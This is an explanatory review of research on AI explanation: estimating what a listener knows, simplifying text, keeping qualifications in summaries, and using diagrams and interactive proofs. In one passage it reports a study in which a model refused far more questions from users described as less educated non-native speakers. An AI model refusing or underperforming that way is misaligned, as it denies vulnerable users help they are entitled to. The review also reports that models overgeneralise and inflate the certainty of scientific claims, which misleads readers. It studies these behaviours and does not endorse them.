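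Palta and colleagues found that users seemed to dislike replies that were too basic for them, especially on complex tasks, but did not seem to mind expert-level replies. These results are correlations, and the satisfaction scores are a model's estimates from the conversations. Still, they suggest that developers who tuned a model to please its users would have little reason to stop it from giving replies those users can't follow.

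Beyond a small amount, more of a person's writing may not help a system judge what they know. In *Can AI Guess What You Know?*, Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026) gave seven models the messages from a company's Slack workspace and asked them how well each person knew various technical terms. The 27 participants then rated their own knowledge from 0 to 100. The models' estimates differed from these ratings by an average of between 21 points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 33 points (GPT-4o). The models did badly on people who had written very little, but above that level, more messages did not reliably improve the estimates. Much workplace chat consists of greetings and scheduling, which reveal little about anyone's expertise.

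Another possible clue is how people type. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) recorded the keystrokes of 40 students as they asked a chatbot 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business. The students rated their own expertise for each question on a five-level scale. Experts typed technical terms faster and more evenly than beginners. A model that used both the text and the typing estimated expertise with an average error of 0.40 levels, compared with 1.16 for the best earlier method.

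That comparison overstates the new method's advantage. About half of the questions came from students who rated themselves as novices, so a program that always answered "novice" would be off by only about 0.95 levels. The new method also had ten examples from the same student, each labelled with the student's own rating. Its error was 0.49 with those examples and the text alone, so the typing made a fairly small difference. Park and colleagues also found that students were more satisfied with answers written for their level (4.36 out of 5, against 3.71). But the chatbot wrote those answers using the level the students had reported, so the gain shows the value of asking people their level.

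Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, compared asking with guessing more directly. Given only the user's question, GPT-4o and DeepSeek's V4-Pro picked the right level of expertise out of five between 16% and 22% of the time, about the same as chance. V4-Pro is much newer than GPT-4o but did hardly any better. This is probably because the question doesn't contain the information needed, since a novice can copy a question full of jargon from a web page.

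Cao and Huang then built a system called PASSING, which asks the user one or two questions before it answers. To learn what to ask, it practised on simulated users. For each topic, GPT-5 drew up a prerequisite graph, and the researchers hid more of it from the simulated users who were supposed to know less. With human participants, the system picked the right level between 56% and 77% of the time. However, the participants were playing assigned roles and had a list of the concepts someone at their level should know. Real listeners have patchier knowledge and may be unsure of what they know.

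Even a correct expertise level leaves out much of what an explainer needs to know. Two family doctors might both be rated "intermediate" on the epilepsy result, one because they have forgotten their genetics and the other because they never learned how drugs interact. They need different explanations, and a knowledge state could distinguish them where a single rating cannot. PASSING's short question-and-answer conversations might supply some of the evidence needed to work out a listener's knowledge state.

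### A current design for the whole loop

*Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (Liu, Li and Briskin, 2026) describes how these steps might fit together when an author and an audience never meet. The proposed system would keep a listener model, which the paper calls an "audience model", of a reader's knowledge, interests, goals and preferences. The model would start as a description of the intended readers, and the system would revise it as each person asked questions or used the display.

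In one example, a journalist wants to report a finding that coffee may lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, with different versions for general readers, health workers and researchers. If a general reader asked what insulin does, the system might reply with an animated analogy. It would judge how well people understand from the kinds of questions they ask and how far they follow them up, and use that to decide whether to elaborate, simplify, offer evidence or summarise.

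Whoever writes the explanation would also have to say what readers should be able to do afterwards, such as recall a detail or compare two theories. The system could then check whether a reader can do it, whereas a chatbot that only answers questions has no set goal to check against.

Liu and colleagues argue that the memory features of current chatbots are not good enough to serve as audience models, partly because they may not separate what a user knows from what the user has misunderstood. This matters because someone who thinks insulin is a kind of sugar needs a correction first, whereas someone who has never heard of it needs a definition.

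The paper sets out a research plan for a system that has not been built or tested. It leaves open how to represent what a reader knows and how to tell, without interrupting, whether the reader is following. The plan to treat questions off the main topic as out of scope and steer people back also looks risky, because a question that seems irrelevant may show that the person lacks background they need. For example, a doctor who asks how the liver deals with alcohol may be trying to work out what an enzyme does.

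### How the estimate goes wrong

A wrong estimate of what a listener knows can prevent the system from getting the evidence that would correct it. If the system wrongly treats a listener as a beginner, it may offer only simple material and questions, so the listener never has a chance to show that they know more. If it wrongly treats the listener as already knowing about enzymes, it skips them, and may then attribute the listener's trouble with the next idea to that idea being hard.

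A system can use a listener's stated level of education, but only as a rough guide to what they know about a particular subject. *ELI-Why* (2025), for example, had language models write explanations for three educational backgrounds. A retired electrician who has had epilepsy for thirty years may still know more about seizure drugs than a history professor does.

Models can also treat people worse because of what they learn about them. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara put short invented biographies in front of test questions. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused to answer nearly 11% of the questions when the biography described someone with little education who was not a native speaker of English, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. The models in that study are now old, and newer ones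 may behave differently, but any system that adapts to its listener has to draw conclusions from what it learns about them, and could fail in the same way.

It is safer to use a listener's education as a starting estimate that their answers can quickly override. Suppose a system gives one listener a 0.2 chance of knowing about enzymes and another a 0.6 chance, purely because of their schooling. With the slip and guess rates from before and no learning step, two correct answers from each would raise the estimates to about 0.84 and 0.97. The gap would shrink from 0.4 to about 0.13, whereas it would stay at 0.4 if the system never asked any questions.

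Listeners also say they understand when they don't, out of politeness, to save time or because they believe they do. Suppose that 95% of people who understand an idea say "yes" when asked whether it makes sense, but so do 80% of those who don't understand it. If a system estimates a 0.4 probability that a listener understands, the knowledge tracing formula raises that estimate after a "yes" to only 0.38 ÷ 0.86, or 0.44. A question that requires the listener to use the idea, such as what would happen with a different antidepressant, is much more informative because it is harder to answer without understanding.

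Human tutors have similar trouble. Michelene Chi, Stephanie Siler and Heisawn Jeong found in *Can Tutors Monitor Students' Understanding Accurately?* (2004) that tutors could judge how much of the correct account a student had learned, but were poor at diagnosing the student's own mistaken account. Software might eventually detect confusion from behaviour or physiological signals, though *I don't know anything about laptops!* lists this as future work.

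Asking more questions can also frustrate users, and Cao and Huang found that this tended to happen when the questions were too hard. Users put up with easy questions more readily, but those are also easier to answer correctly by guessing. If the doctor had a 50% chance of guessing the answer about enzymes, instead of 20%, a correct reply would have raised the system's estimate from 0.4 to only 0.55.

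## What is gained and what is lost when an AI simplifies?

Once a system has estimated what a listener knows, it has to put the result into words the listener can follow. This usually means simplifying, which language models will do at a request as short as "explain this to a patient". Readers find the simpler text easier and sometimes learn more from it, but they may come away with a broader or more certain claim than the original made.

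### What simplification does to a text

*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that a Google team built with a version of its Gemini model to simplify difficult web pages. In a passage from a medical paper about a lung disease, the system replaced "poor prognosis" with "a poor outlook", split a long sentence in two, and defined emphysema as a disease that damages the air sacs in the lungs. The passage grew from 90 words to 115 because definitions are longer than the terms they explain. Simplifying is therefore different from summarising, though models often do both at once.

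The rewrite also changed the meaning in places. The paper calls the disease "increasingly recognized", which means doctors identify it more often, but the simplified version describes it as "becoming more common". This was a mistake, since the team had designed the system to lose as little information as possible.

Heavier simplification also drops qualifications and substitutes analogies. The table takes one sentence about the invented epilepsy drugs through three levels.

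| Version | Text | What the step removes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Among carriers on both drugs, 40% had seizures again within a year, against 8% of other patients on the pair, because the variant disables one of the two enzymes that activate drug A and drug B blocks the other. | |
| Level 1 | Two liver proteins can activate drug A. One does not work in carriers, and drug B blocks the other. So 40% of carriers on both drugs had seizures again within a year. | The comparison with other patients, and the term "enzyme" |
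| Level 2 | In carriers, drug B stops the liver from activating drug A, so seizures often return. | The two proteins, the percentage and the period |
| Level 3 | The antidepressant keeps your seizure medicine from switching on. | The restriction to carriers, the word "often" and the seizures |

Level 1 loses little because it still explains the whole mechanism, in shorter sentences. Level 2 no longer explains why other patients are safe. Level 3 is good enough for the carrier it addresses, but a carrier who repeated it to a friend on the same two drugs would probably mislead the friend. Starting the sentence with "Because of your gene variant" would prevent this and add only five words.

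### What readability formulas measure

Writers often check a simplified text with a readability formula. One of the best known is the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which Peter Kincaid and colleagues published in 1975 for the US Navy. It estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The level 3 sentence has 9 words and 17 syllables, so its grade is 3.51 + 22.29 − 15.59 = 10.2, which suits a fifteen-year-old. The grade is high mainly because "antidepressant" has five syllables, although most people who take one know the word. Replacing it with "blue pill" would lower the grade to 4.8, but would confuse a patient who takes two kinds of blue pill.

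An explanation can have a low Flesch-Kincaid grade and still be unclear. "Each sheaf on a space has a stalk at each point" is graduate-level mathematics, but its eleven one-syllable words give it a grade of 0.5, below the first year of school. Reversing the words would not change the score, and neither would changing "blocks" to "helps" in level 1, which would make that sentence false. The formula measures only the length of words and sentences, so it cannot detect undefined terms, missing steps or errors. Guidroz and colleagues found that changes in the score had only a limited correlation with people's ratings of how easy a text was, so they had a language model rate readability instead.

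### Asking a model for a particular level

People often ask a model to write for a certain level of education, and *ELI-Why* tested how well this works. The researchers had GPT-4 generate about 30,000 "why" questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, and kept 13,392 of them after filtering. They asked GPT-4 to explain the answers to adults whose education had ended at elementary school, high school or graduate school.

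For 400 of the questions, participants acting as teachers judged which of the three backgrounds an explanation suited. Three people judged each explanation, and the majority verdict matched the intended background only about half the time, compared with a third for guessing. The researchers also collected explanations from the web for 40 questions, taking simple ones from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five and advanced ones from journals. The judges matched 79% of these to the right background.

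The judges thought most of GPT-4's explanations were at high-school level. The explanations for graduates were nearly twice as long as those for the elementary level, but their sentences averaged only 20 words, compared with 18. The researchers also used Flesch Reading Ease, a related formula in which higher scores mean easier text. Explanations for the three levels averaged 54, 46 and 35, but scores varied so much within each level that the ranges overlapped heavily.

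The kind of reason given also differed by level. About 64% of the graduate explanations described how something happens, compared with 55% of the elementary ones, and the rest described what it is for. For example, the drying of the anther tips explains how a plant sheds pollen, while reproduction is what the shedding is for. A simpler explanation may therefore answer a different question from the one the listener had in mind.

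In a second study, adults with each background judged whether an explanation contained an idea new to them and connected that idea with something they knew. If it contained nothing new, they got the explanation from the next level up, and if the new idea didn't connect, they got the one from the level below. Explanations from the web were informative about 20% more often than GPT-4's, in relative terms. Participants with graduate degrees in physics found a GPT-4 explanation that was both informative and written for their level on only 19% of the questions.

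The comparison somewhat favours the web explanations, because two researchers picked each one with the level in mind and could reject unsuitable candidates, while GPT-4 had only one attempt. The researchers used a 2023 version of GPT-4.

Smaller models had similar trouble in an earlier experiment. In *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control*, Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov (2024) asked four models to make decisions, such as whether a post was hate speech, and to justify each one in three sentences for a college, high-school, middle-school or sixth-grade student. The justifications' measured reading difficulty changed in the requested direction, but by less than it should have. Five annotators read 200 of the justifications and recognised the requested level 23.7% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They also rated the four levels almost equally coherent.

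One possible reason is that the models wrote each level in a separate session, so they had no other version to compare it with. A system that wrote all the levels together might make them more distinct.

### Whether readers understand more

Guidroz and colleagues ran a much larger experiment than earlier ones on how simplification affects comprehension. They recruited 4,563 adults through a survey platform and gave them texts on a subject they had no background in. The 31 texts came from medical papers, biology, law, finance, literature and philosophy, and aerospace and computing. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the original text, the simplified text or both, and varied whether they could look back at the text while answering questions. Each text had two multiple-choice questions, each with five options.

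People who could look back at the text answered 44.3% of the questions correctly when they read the originals and 48.2% when they read the simplified versions, a gain of 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.3). Medical papers showed the largest gain, at 14.6 points, compared with 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computing, and 3.5 for law. The overall gain was about the same when people could not look back.

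These are modest gains. Guessing would give 20%, and readers of the simplified texts still missed more than half of the questions. The test was also not very demanding, as it mostly checked whether people could recognise what a passage had stated, not whether they could apply an idea to a new case. However, the participants had no particular reason to care about the texts and may have hurried to collect their payment, so a patient reading about their own illness might gain more.

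The question with the largest gain, 38 points, was about the lung disease that the simplified text wrongly described as becoming more common. The text helped people answer that question but also gave them a false belief that the test didn't check for.

Simplification also raised people's confidence in their answers by 0.24 on a five-point scale and made the task feel easier by 0.33. Confidence rose even in subjects where accuracy hardly improved, so it is a poor measure of how well readers have understood.

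### Qualifications that go missing

Scientific claims are usually limited to certain people, doses or periods, and models often leave out these limits when they summarise. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. One original reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the doses, the placebo and the period, and added a claim of safety that was not in the original conclusion.

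Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as broad if it used the present tense for a past finding, recommended an action, or left out quantities and so seemed to cover a whole category. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a broad conclusion. The models' summaries of the same abstracts had more broad conclusions, and asking the models to avoid inaccuracies often increased the number further.

| Model | Broad conclusions per 100 summaries, simple request | Same, when asked to avoid inaccuracies |
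|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The researchers also compared model summaries of 100 full medical articles with summaries that experts had written for a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly more likely than the articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The difference in frequency is smaller than that ratio suggests. If a quarter of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, about 62% of the models' would, or two and a half times as many.

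Human journalists also make this kind of mistake, including in coverage of this study. According to Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. But the comparison with experts used only 600 of those summaries, none of them from Llama.

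Peters and Chin-Yee used a strict measure under which a change of tense was enough to make a conclusion count as broad, so some summaries had loosened the wording only slightly. One summary turned a finding that caffeinated coffee "did not" cause more extra heartbeats into a claim that it "does not". They acknowledge that broad claims are not always a problem, and they checked only whether a summary went beyond its original.

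Loosened wording does more harm if readers take it literally, and some evidence suggests laypeople do this more than experts. In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 432 people rated on a five-point scale how widely 18 research conclusions applied. When a conclusion had no qualification, as in "statins reduce the risk", psychologists rated it about 0.3 points narrower than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers about 0.5 points narrower. An expert may therefore think a short sentence is harmless because other experts will supply the missing limits.

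ChatGPT-5 read the unqualified conclusions even more broadly than laypeople did. When asked how best to report a typical positive finding, it chose the unqualified "XYZ is an effective treatment" 52% of the time. Only 6% of people chose that wording, and 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment". DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly agreed with the people, so this tendency is not common to all models.

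Newer models also change how certain a claim sounds. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite 397 scientific findings as newspaper reports, then had another model judge whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original. The judge agreed with the consensus of human raters better than a typical rater did. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the findings and Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 70%, both usually raising it. GPT-5.4 changed 46%, but lowered the certainty about twice as often as it raised it. On the same measure, human journalists had changed 24%, though under different conditions.

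In a different task, five smaller models simplified sentences from X-ray reports for patients and changed the certainty of between 12.5% and 27% of the sentences. When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased X-ray sentences, 20% sounded more certain after one round and 40% after five. This increase is a problem for chains of explainers, in which each system restates the result for a weaker one.

The two studies also disagree about remedies. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend making a model's word choices as predictable as possible, because broad conclusions were rarer at that setting, but Belem and colleagues found that this setting led to more changes in certainty. Claude models were among the most faithful in the first study but not in the second. The studies measured different things, so a model may preserve the scope of a claim while changing how certain it sounds. Instructions to preserve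 meaning and certainty reduced the share of newspaper rewrites with changed certainty from 64% to 42% on average.

*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* rated model-written scientific summaries of cancer research 88.9% faithful, compared with 61.6% for plain-language summaries by human experts. But the experts summarised different papers for a different audience. Plain-language summaries also often add background that is not in the paper, which may count as invention when the summary is checked against the paper.

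### Short explanations and accurate ones

Better models may make fewer mistakes, but even a perfect one would have to leave things out to be brief. Daniel Weld and Gagan Bansal call this a "central tension between a concise explanation and an accurate one". In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018), they discuss a program that predicted a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia by adding up 56 components. One component lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma, so anyone who relied on the program might have sent them home. Doctors knew that asthma raises the risk. The program probably learned the opposite because asthma patients had received prompt and aggressive treatment.

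A short account of that program might mention only age and cancer. It would be accurate but would leave out the component that doctors most needed to see. Which details can safely be left out depends on how the listener will use the explanation, and the explainer may not know this.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared summaries at a Dutch hospital. The model's averaged 124 words and the physicians' 204. Reviewers gave the model's summaries a median of 5.0 out of 5 for conciseness and 4.5 for completeness, and the physicians' 4.5 for conciseness and 5.0 for completeness. They found no significant difference in correctness. The median totals were equal, but a total gives conciseness and completeness the same weight, and brevity would not make up for leaving out an allergy.

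Extreme brevity may not make a text easier to read, because a sentence that has to cover a whole paper has no room to define its terms. *SciZoom* (2026) tests models on condensing papers of more than 12,000 words into about 20. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that very short model-written summaries can be less readable than the abstracts they condense.

### Whether readers open the longer version

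To address this tension, Weld and Bansal propose interactive explanations that let users "drill down until they are satisfied with their understanding". A layered explanation of the epilepsy result would start with level 3 and let the reader open level 2, level 1 and finally the original data. This would also spare experts the extra definitions that can slow them down. Guidroz and colleagues suggest something similar, where a reader highlights a difficult passage on a web page and gets a simpler version alongside the original.

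Layers only prevent misunderstanding if people open them, and there is little direct evidence that they do. In the Google experiment, the researchers gave two of the groups both versions of each text, so the results don't show how many people would have asked for the original. In *ELI-Why*, the procedure moved learners between levels according to their answers, so it didn't rely on them to decide when they needed more.

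Wikipedia offers discouraging evidence about whether readers look beyond a first text. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi et al., 2020) found about one click on a reference for every 300 page views in a month of data from the English edition. A reference is less inviting than a fuller explanation, and many visitors want only a single fact. But readers clicked references more often on short and low-quality pages, which suggests that they look further when the first text leaves them unsatisfied.

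If so, a clear and confident top layer gives readers less reason to open the next one. In Weld and Bansal's account, readers stop when they are satisfied, and a simplified text can satisfy people without informing them. Weld and Bansal also cite research by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, who found that people preferred an explanation with one cause to one with several, even when the single cause was less likely to be right.

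The top layer therefore needs to be safe for someone who reads nothing else. It can leave out the mechanism, but should keep the limits of the claim, such as whom it applies to and how certain it is. It can also tell readers when they need the next layer. For the epilepsy patient, it might advise reading on before starting any new medicine.

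## When do pictures and interactive displays help?

Some results are easier to take in from a picture than from any text. AI systems can now draw diagrams, animate theorems and build interactive pages on request. People usually prefer these to plain text, but only a few experiments have tested whether people also understand more from them, with mixed results.

### Why a diagram can help

Larkin and Simon (1987) argued in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words* that a diagram can be better than a text containing the same information if it makes useful inferences easier. They call two representations informationally equivalent if a reader can infer everything in each from the other. The two are also computationally equivalent if any inference that is quick and easy from one is quick and easy from the other.

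One of their examples is a puzzle about two weights. Weight 1 hangs from the left end of a rope that runs over pulley A. Pulley A hangs from the left end of a second rope, which runs over pulley B, under pulley C and up to the ceiling. Pulley B hangs from the ceiling. Weight 2 hangs from both pulley C and the right end of the first rope. If nothing moves, how many times heavier is weight 2 than weight 1?

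Everyone Larkin and Simon watched reached for a pencil and drew a sketch. The solution takes four steps:

1. Let weight 1 be one unit. The rope over pulley A then pulls with a force of 1 at both ends.
2. Both sides of that rope pull down on pulley A, so the rope holding pulley A pulls with a force of 1 + 1 = 2.
3. That rope also passes under pulley C and pulls up on both sides of it, so pulley C lifts weight 2 with a force of 2 + 2 = 4.
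4. The rope over pulley A lifts weight 2 with a force of 1, so weight 2 is 4 + 1 = 5 times as heavy as weight 1.

Finding the right facts is harder than doing the arithmetic. Step 4 needs both of the things that hold up weight 2. The description mentions them far apart, but in a drawing they both touch the weight. Larkin and Simon modelled a solver that had to check 138 items when it searched a list of the stated facts. When they arranged the same facts by location, it hardly had to search at all. The model shows why a drawing reduces searching, but not how much time a person would save.

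Drawing also reveals facts that a text leaves implicit. The description "a line crosses two parallel lines" implies eight angles without mentioning any of them. Anyone who draws the lines can see all eight angles and which are equal.

Larkin and Simon define a diagram as information organised by position in two dimensions, so even a small table counts. This one shows which of the two liver enzymes can activate the epilepsy patient's drug A:

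| | Not on drug B | On drug B |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-carrier** | Both | First only |
| **Carrier** | Second only | Neither |

The table shows at a glance that neither the gene variant nor drug B is enough to cause the problem alone. The patient's version of the story leaves this fact out, while the table includes it in fewer than 20 words.

However, readers need to know how to interpret a diagram before it can help them. A chess expert sees an open file, a clear line of squares towards the opponent's side, where a beginner sees only some empty squares. Larkin and Simon suggest that physics students who "refuse to draw diagrams" may not know how to draw conclusions from them, which would make the diagrams useless to them.

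### When pictures help people learn

Psychologists often explain the effects of pictures through cognitive load, the demand a task makes on a person's limited working memory. Extraneous load is the effort of coping with poor presentation, such as hunting for the figure a paragraph describes, while germane load is the effort of understanding the subject. In Richard Mayer's theory of multimedia learning, people process words and pictures through separate channels, each with a limited capacity, and learn more when they connect the two.

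This theory also predicts when pictures will distract. In *Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience*, Taneja, Singh and Goel (2026) turned the theory into instructions for an AI tutor. The tutor should choose pictures that explain something over decorative ones, put each one next to the text it belongs to, and use it to add information instead of repeating the text. The reason pictures help is less certain than this advice. *External Cognition*, a review of how graphics work, quotes a 1992 complaint that many studies had found pictures helpful but nobody clearly understood why.

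Taneja and colleagues tested their tutor on 124 adults in the United States who had majored in biology. Everyone watched a video about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and then studied the topic for 15 to 25 minutes with one of three randomly assigned systems: a chatbot that answered with text and textbook pictures, the same chatbot without the pictures, or a search tool that highlighted passages and figures in the textbook.

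On a ten-question test, the group with pictures averaged 7.24, the text-only group 6.55 and the search group 6.77. Only the difference between the two chatbot groups was statistically significant, and it was moderate, at about 0.6 standard deviations. But seven of the ten questions involved visuals, which favoured people who had studied with pictures, and an earlier version of the tutor had produced no significant gain.

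People rated the two chatbots about equally, and both above the search tool, although the text-only chatbot taught them no more than the search tool did. Taneja and colleagues suggest that the text-only chatbot's users mistook easy reading for learning. Seven people who used the chatbot with pictures complained of cognitive overload, compared with five in the text-only group.

The tutor also only had to choose among pictures that professional illustrators had already drawn for the textbook, an advantage that a system explaining a new result would lack.

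### Animated theorems

*TheoremExplainAgent* (Ku, Chong and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to make videos that explain theorems. One model plans the video scene by scene and writes the narration, which a speech generator reads aloud. Another writes the animation as a program in Manim, a software library known from the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown. If the program crashes, the model reads the error message and tries again, for up to five attempts in total.

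The researchers tested the system on 240 theorems from mathematics, physics, chemistry and computer science, ranging from high-school to graduate level. OpenAI's o3-mini produced a complete video for 93.8% of them, and GPT-4o for 55%. Automatic scoring gave o3-mini's videos 0.77 out of 1 overall, the same as ten videos made by people. The AI videos scored higher on logical flow (0.89 against 0.70) and lower on layout (0.61 against 0.73), often because labels overlapped or shapes were the wrong size.

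The videos may not explain equally well despite their equal totals, because the automatic scores for accuracy and logical flow barely correlated with human ratings of the same videos (0.14 and 0.16). The researchers also didn't test whether viewers learned anything.

In one case, a video revealed the mistake behind a model's wrong answer about chain codes, which describe the outline of a shape as a list of numbered steps, such as 0 for right and 1 for up. A reader could not tell from the model's written explanation why the answer was wrong, because the model seemed to understand the method. In the video, misplaced arrows showed that it had matched the codes to the wrong directions. Asking for a picture may be a useful check on an explanation, because an animation has to put every arrow somewhere and cannot stay vague the way a text can.

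Newer systems have solved much of the production problem. Liang and Liao (2026), in *ManimCode*, trained a small model to write an animation, look at frames from it, list the faults and revise the program. When they used it to produce the animations in Ku and colleagues' system, completed videos rose from 53 to all 239. With the same model, another system, *Code2Video* (2025), completed 107 of its 117 lectures, up from 19. *See Before You Code* (2026) reports a system that takes 72 seconds per video with GPT-5.4, half as long as Code2Video.

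Revision can still go wrong. In one of Liang and Liao's examples, the model moved a list down to stop it overlapping a progress bar, which pushed the end of the list off the screen. The model then moved the list back up, which restored the overlap. The system kept the version with the list cut off.

It is harder to say whether the videos teach better. Liang and Liao report that scores on TeachQuiz, a measure of learning, rose from −2.6 to 27.2, but an AI model rather than a person takes the quiz. *ManiBench* (2026) tests for "visual-logic drift", in which an animation runs but strays from the mathematics it is meant to show. The best model in its small pilot produced working animations for 66.7% of the problems. Across models, the animations covered on average only 18% of the elements listed in the benchmark as important for teaching.

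### Pages built on request

Unlike a video, an interactive page lets readers choose what to look at. Google began offering such pages in its Gemini app and in Search in November 2025. The model writes a new web page for each request, with its own text, pictures and controls. Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2025) announced the feature in *Generative UI*, noting that explaining the microbiome to a five-year-old takes different content and features from explaining it to an adult. A tailored explanation could therefore differ in its controls as well as its words.

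One user asked for an in-depth explanation of fractals, shapes that repeat the same pattern at smaller and smaller scales. The resulting page had a calculator for a fractal's dimension and sliders that built up a snowflake-shaped curve one stage at a time. The sliders let a reader see how the rule for drawing the curve works instead of reading a description of it.

In a paper of the same name, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) had people compare such pages with other answers to the same requests. Raters preferred the generated page to an ordinary formatted chatbot answer 82.8% of the time. When the alternative was a page made by professional web developers, they preferred the generated page 35.3% of the time and the developers' page 50% of the time. The raters saw finished pages, so they didn't experience the wait, which can be a minute or two.

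These figures measure what people like, as does the headline result of *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, an improvement of up to 72% in human preference over ordinary chat. The meiosis experiment gives reason to doubt that people learn more from the format they prefer. *From Passive Consumption to Active Interaction* (2026) measured both preference and learning, comparing interactive help with mathematical proofs to a standard chatbot. Participants clearly preferred the interactive version, but they scored 80% on quizzes with it and 77.5% without it. With eight participants, that difference could easily be due to chance.

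### Proofs that readers can test

*Explorable Proofs* (Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that interaction improves understanding of a proof. The paper's system pairs a written proof with a computer-checkable version in Lean, which it uses to work through any example the reader chooses.

One of their theorems is that x² − 1 is not prime for any whole number x greater than 2. The proof factors n = x² − 1 as r × s, where r = x − 1 and s = x + 1. Because x is greater than 2, both r and s are greater than 1. So n is greater than s, which means s is a factor of n that is neither 1 nor n.

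A reader who moves a slider to x = 5 sees n = 24, r = 4 and s = 6 beside the relevant steps. At x = 2, n is 3, which is prime, and r is 1. The display marks "r > 1" as the step that fails, which shows why the theorem requires x > 2. The reader can also click on n to see which later steps use it.

When a step fails, the argument doesn't cover that case, but the theorem's conclusion may still hold there. At x = 1, for example, r is 0, so the same step fails. But n is also 0, which is not prime, so the conclusion still holds.

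The system prepares a proof in four stages:

1. An AI coding agent writes a Lean proof that follows the written one step by step and uses the same variable names.
2. A language model links each written step to the matching lines of Lean.
3. The agent lists the established facts before and after each line of Lean. By comparing the lists, the system works out which earlier facts each step depends on.
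4. The system runs the Lean proof on example numbers and puts the resulting values into a short template beside each written step.

The numbers on the screen come from running the formal proof, whereas a chatbot would write a new worked example each time and might make a mistake.

Sixteen computer science students each spent 15 minutes studying one pair of related theorems with the system, and 15 minutes studying another pair with a written proof and Google's Gemini chatbot. They then answered questions from memory. An instructor compared their descriptions of the proofs without knowing which tool they had used, and preferred the ones written after using explorable proofs in 77.5% of comparisons for one task and 90% for the other.

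| Measure | Explorable proofs | Proof and chatbot | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness of other answers (0 to 3) | 2.59 | 1.67 | Yes |
| Answers that cited specific steps | 38% | 11% | Yes |
| Scrambled proof steps put in the right position | 59.0% | 63.9% | No |
| Feeling of success (1 to 7) | 6.1 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 3.1 | 3.6 | No |

The students seem to have understood better what the steps do, but not to have remembered their order any better. On average, they looked at 10.8 examples with the new tool but asked the chatbot only 2.8 questions. Kambhamettu and colleagues acknowledge that the speed of trying examples may have mattered more than the formal proof behind them, though they see the two as connected because the proof makes the examples so quick to try.

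Some of the test questions suited the tool. One asked why the theorem fails for x = 2, which the slider shows directly. The students also took the test straight after studying, so the results don't show whether they would remember the proofs or could use the ideas elsewhere. An earlier project, e-Proofs, added visual annotations to proofs in videos. Students liked them, but their comprehension did not measurably improve.

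The method is also far from handling a major new theorem. It works for short algebraic proofs about numbers, and the links can break when the Lean proof proceeds differently from the written one. It also needs a written proof, which the Riemann hypothesis lacked when its formal proof passed certification. Kambhamettu and colleagues leave research-level theorems to future work.

### Where pictures fail

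A picture can persuade people without showing why a result holds. In a bar chart of the epilepsy result, the bar for carriers on both drugs would be five times as tall as the bar for other patients. Most people would conclude that the gene variant causes the problem, but the chart would look the same if the cause were a badly run clinic that most carriers had attended. The table of enzymes is less striking, but it includes a claim about the cause that a pharmacologist could test.

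Interactive displays carry a similar risk. If a template in an explorable proof is wrong, the reader sees incorrect mathematics that appears to be backed by a formal proof. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that this may give the error "unwarranted credibility".

Other pictures mislead because a flat page cannot show all the information. AI systems often find patterns in data with hundreds of measurements per item, and people often view such data as a map of dots in which similar items sit close together. Suppose four groups of patients each carry a different gene variant, and any two groups differ by the same amount. An accurate map would put the four groups at equal distances from each other, which is impossible on a flat page. The best arrangement is a square, whose diagonals are about 1.41 times as long as its sides. A reader would wrongly conclude that the groups at opposite corners differ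 most.

In Larkin and Simon's terms, this map is not informationally equivalent to the data, because nobody could reconstruct the true distances from it. People can read it quickly, but some of what they conclude from it is false. Letting them rotate the data or switch between several views would help, and so would printing the true distances beside the map.

Many results have no obvious picture. To find subjects for animations, Liang and Liao used language models to sort 31,754 Wikipedia topics that describe a concept, method, process or structure. The models identified something directly drawable in 12,516 (39%). The true share may be higher, because the sorting also removed topics that would not fill a section of a textbook.

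A picture of a theorem may not show why the theorem is true. Kambhamettu and colleagues tried their method on a theorem that 3x² + 2 = y² has no whole-number solutions. A reader could try values of x for hours and see every one fail. For example, x = 4 gives 50, which is one more than 7². A graph would show the curve narrowly missing the point (4, 7), but not that it misses every point with whole-number coordinates.

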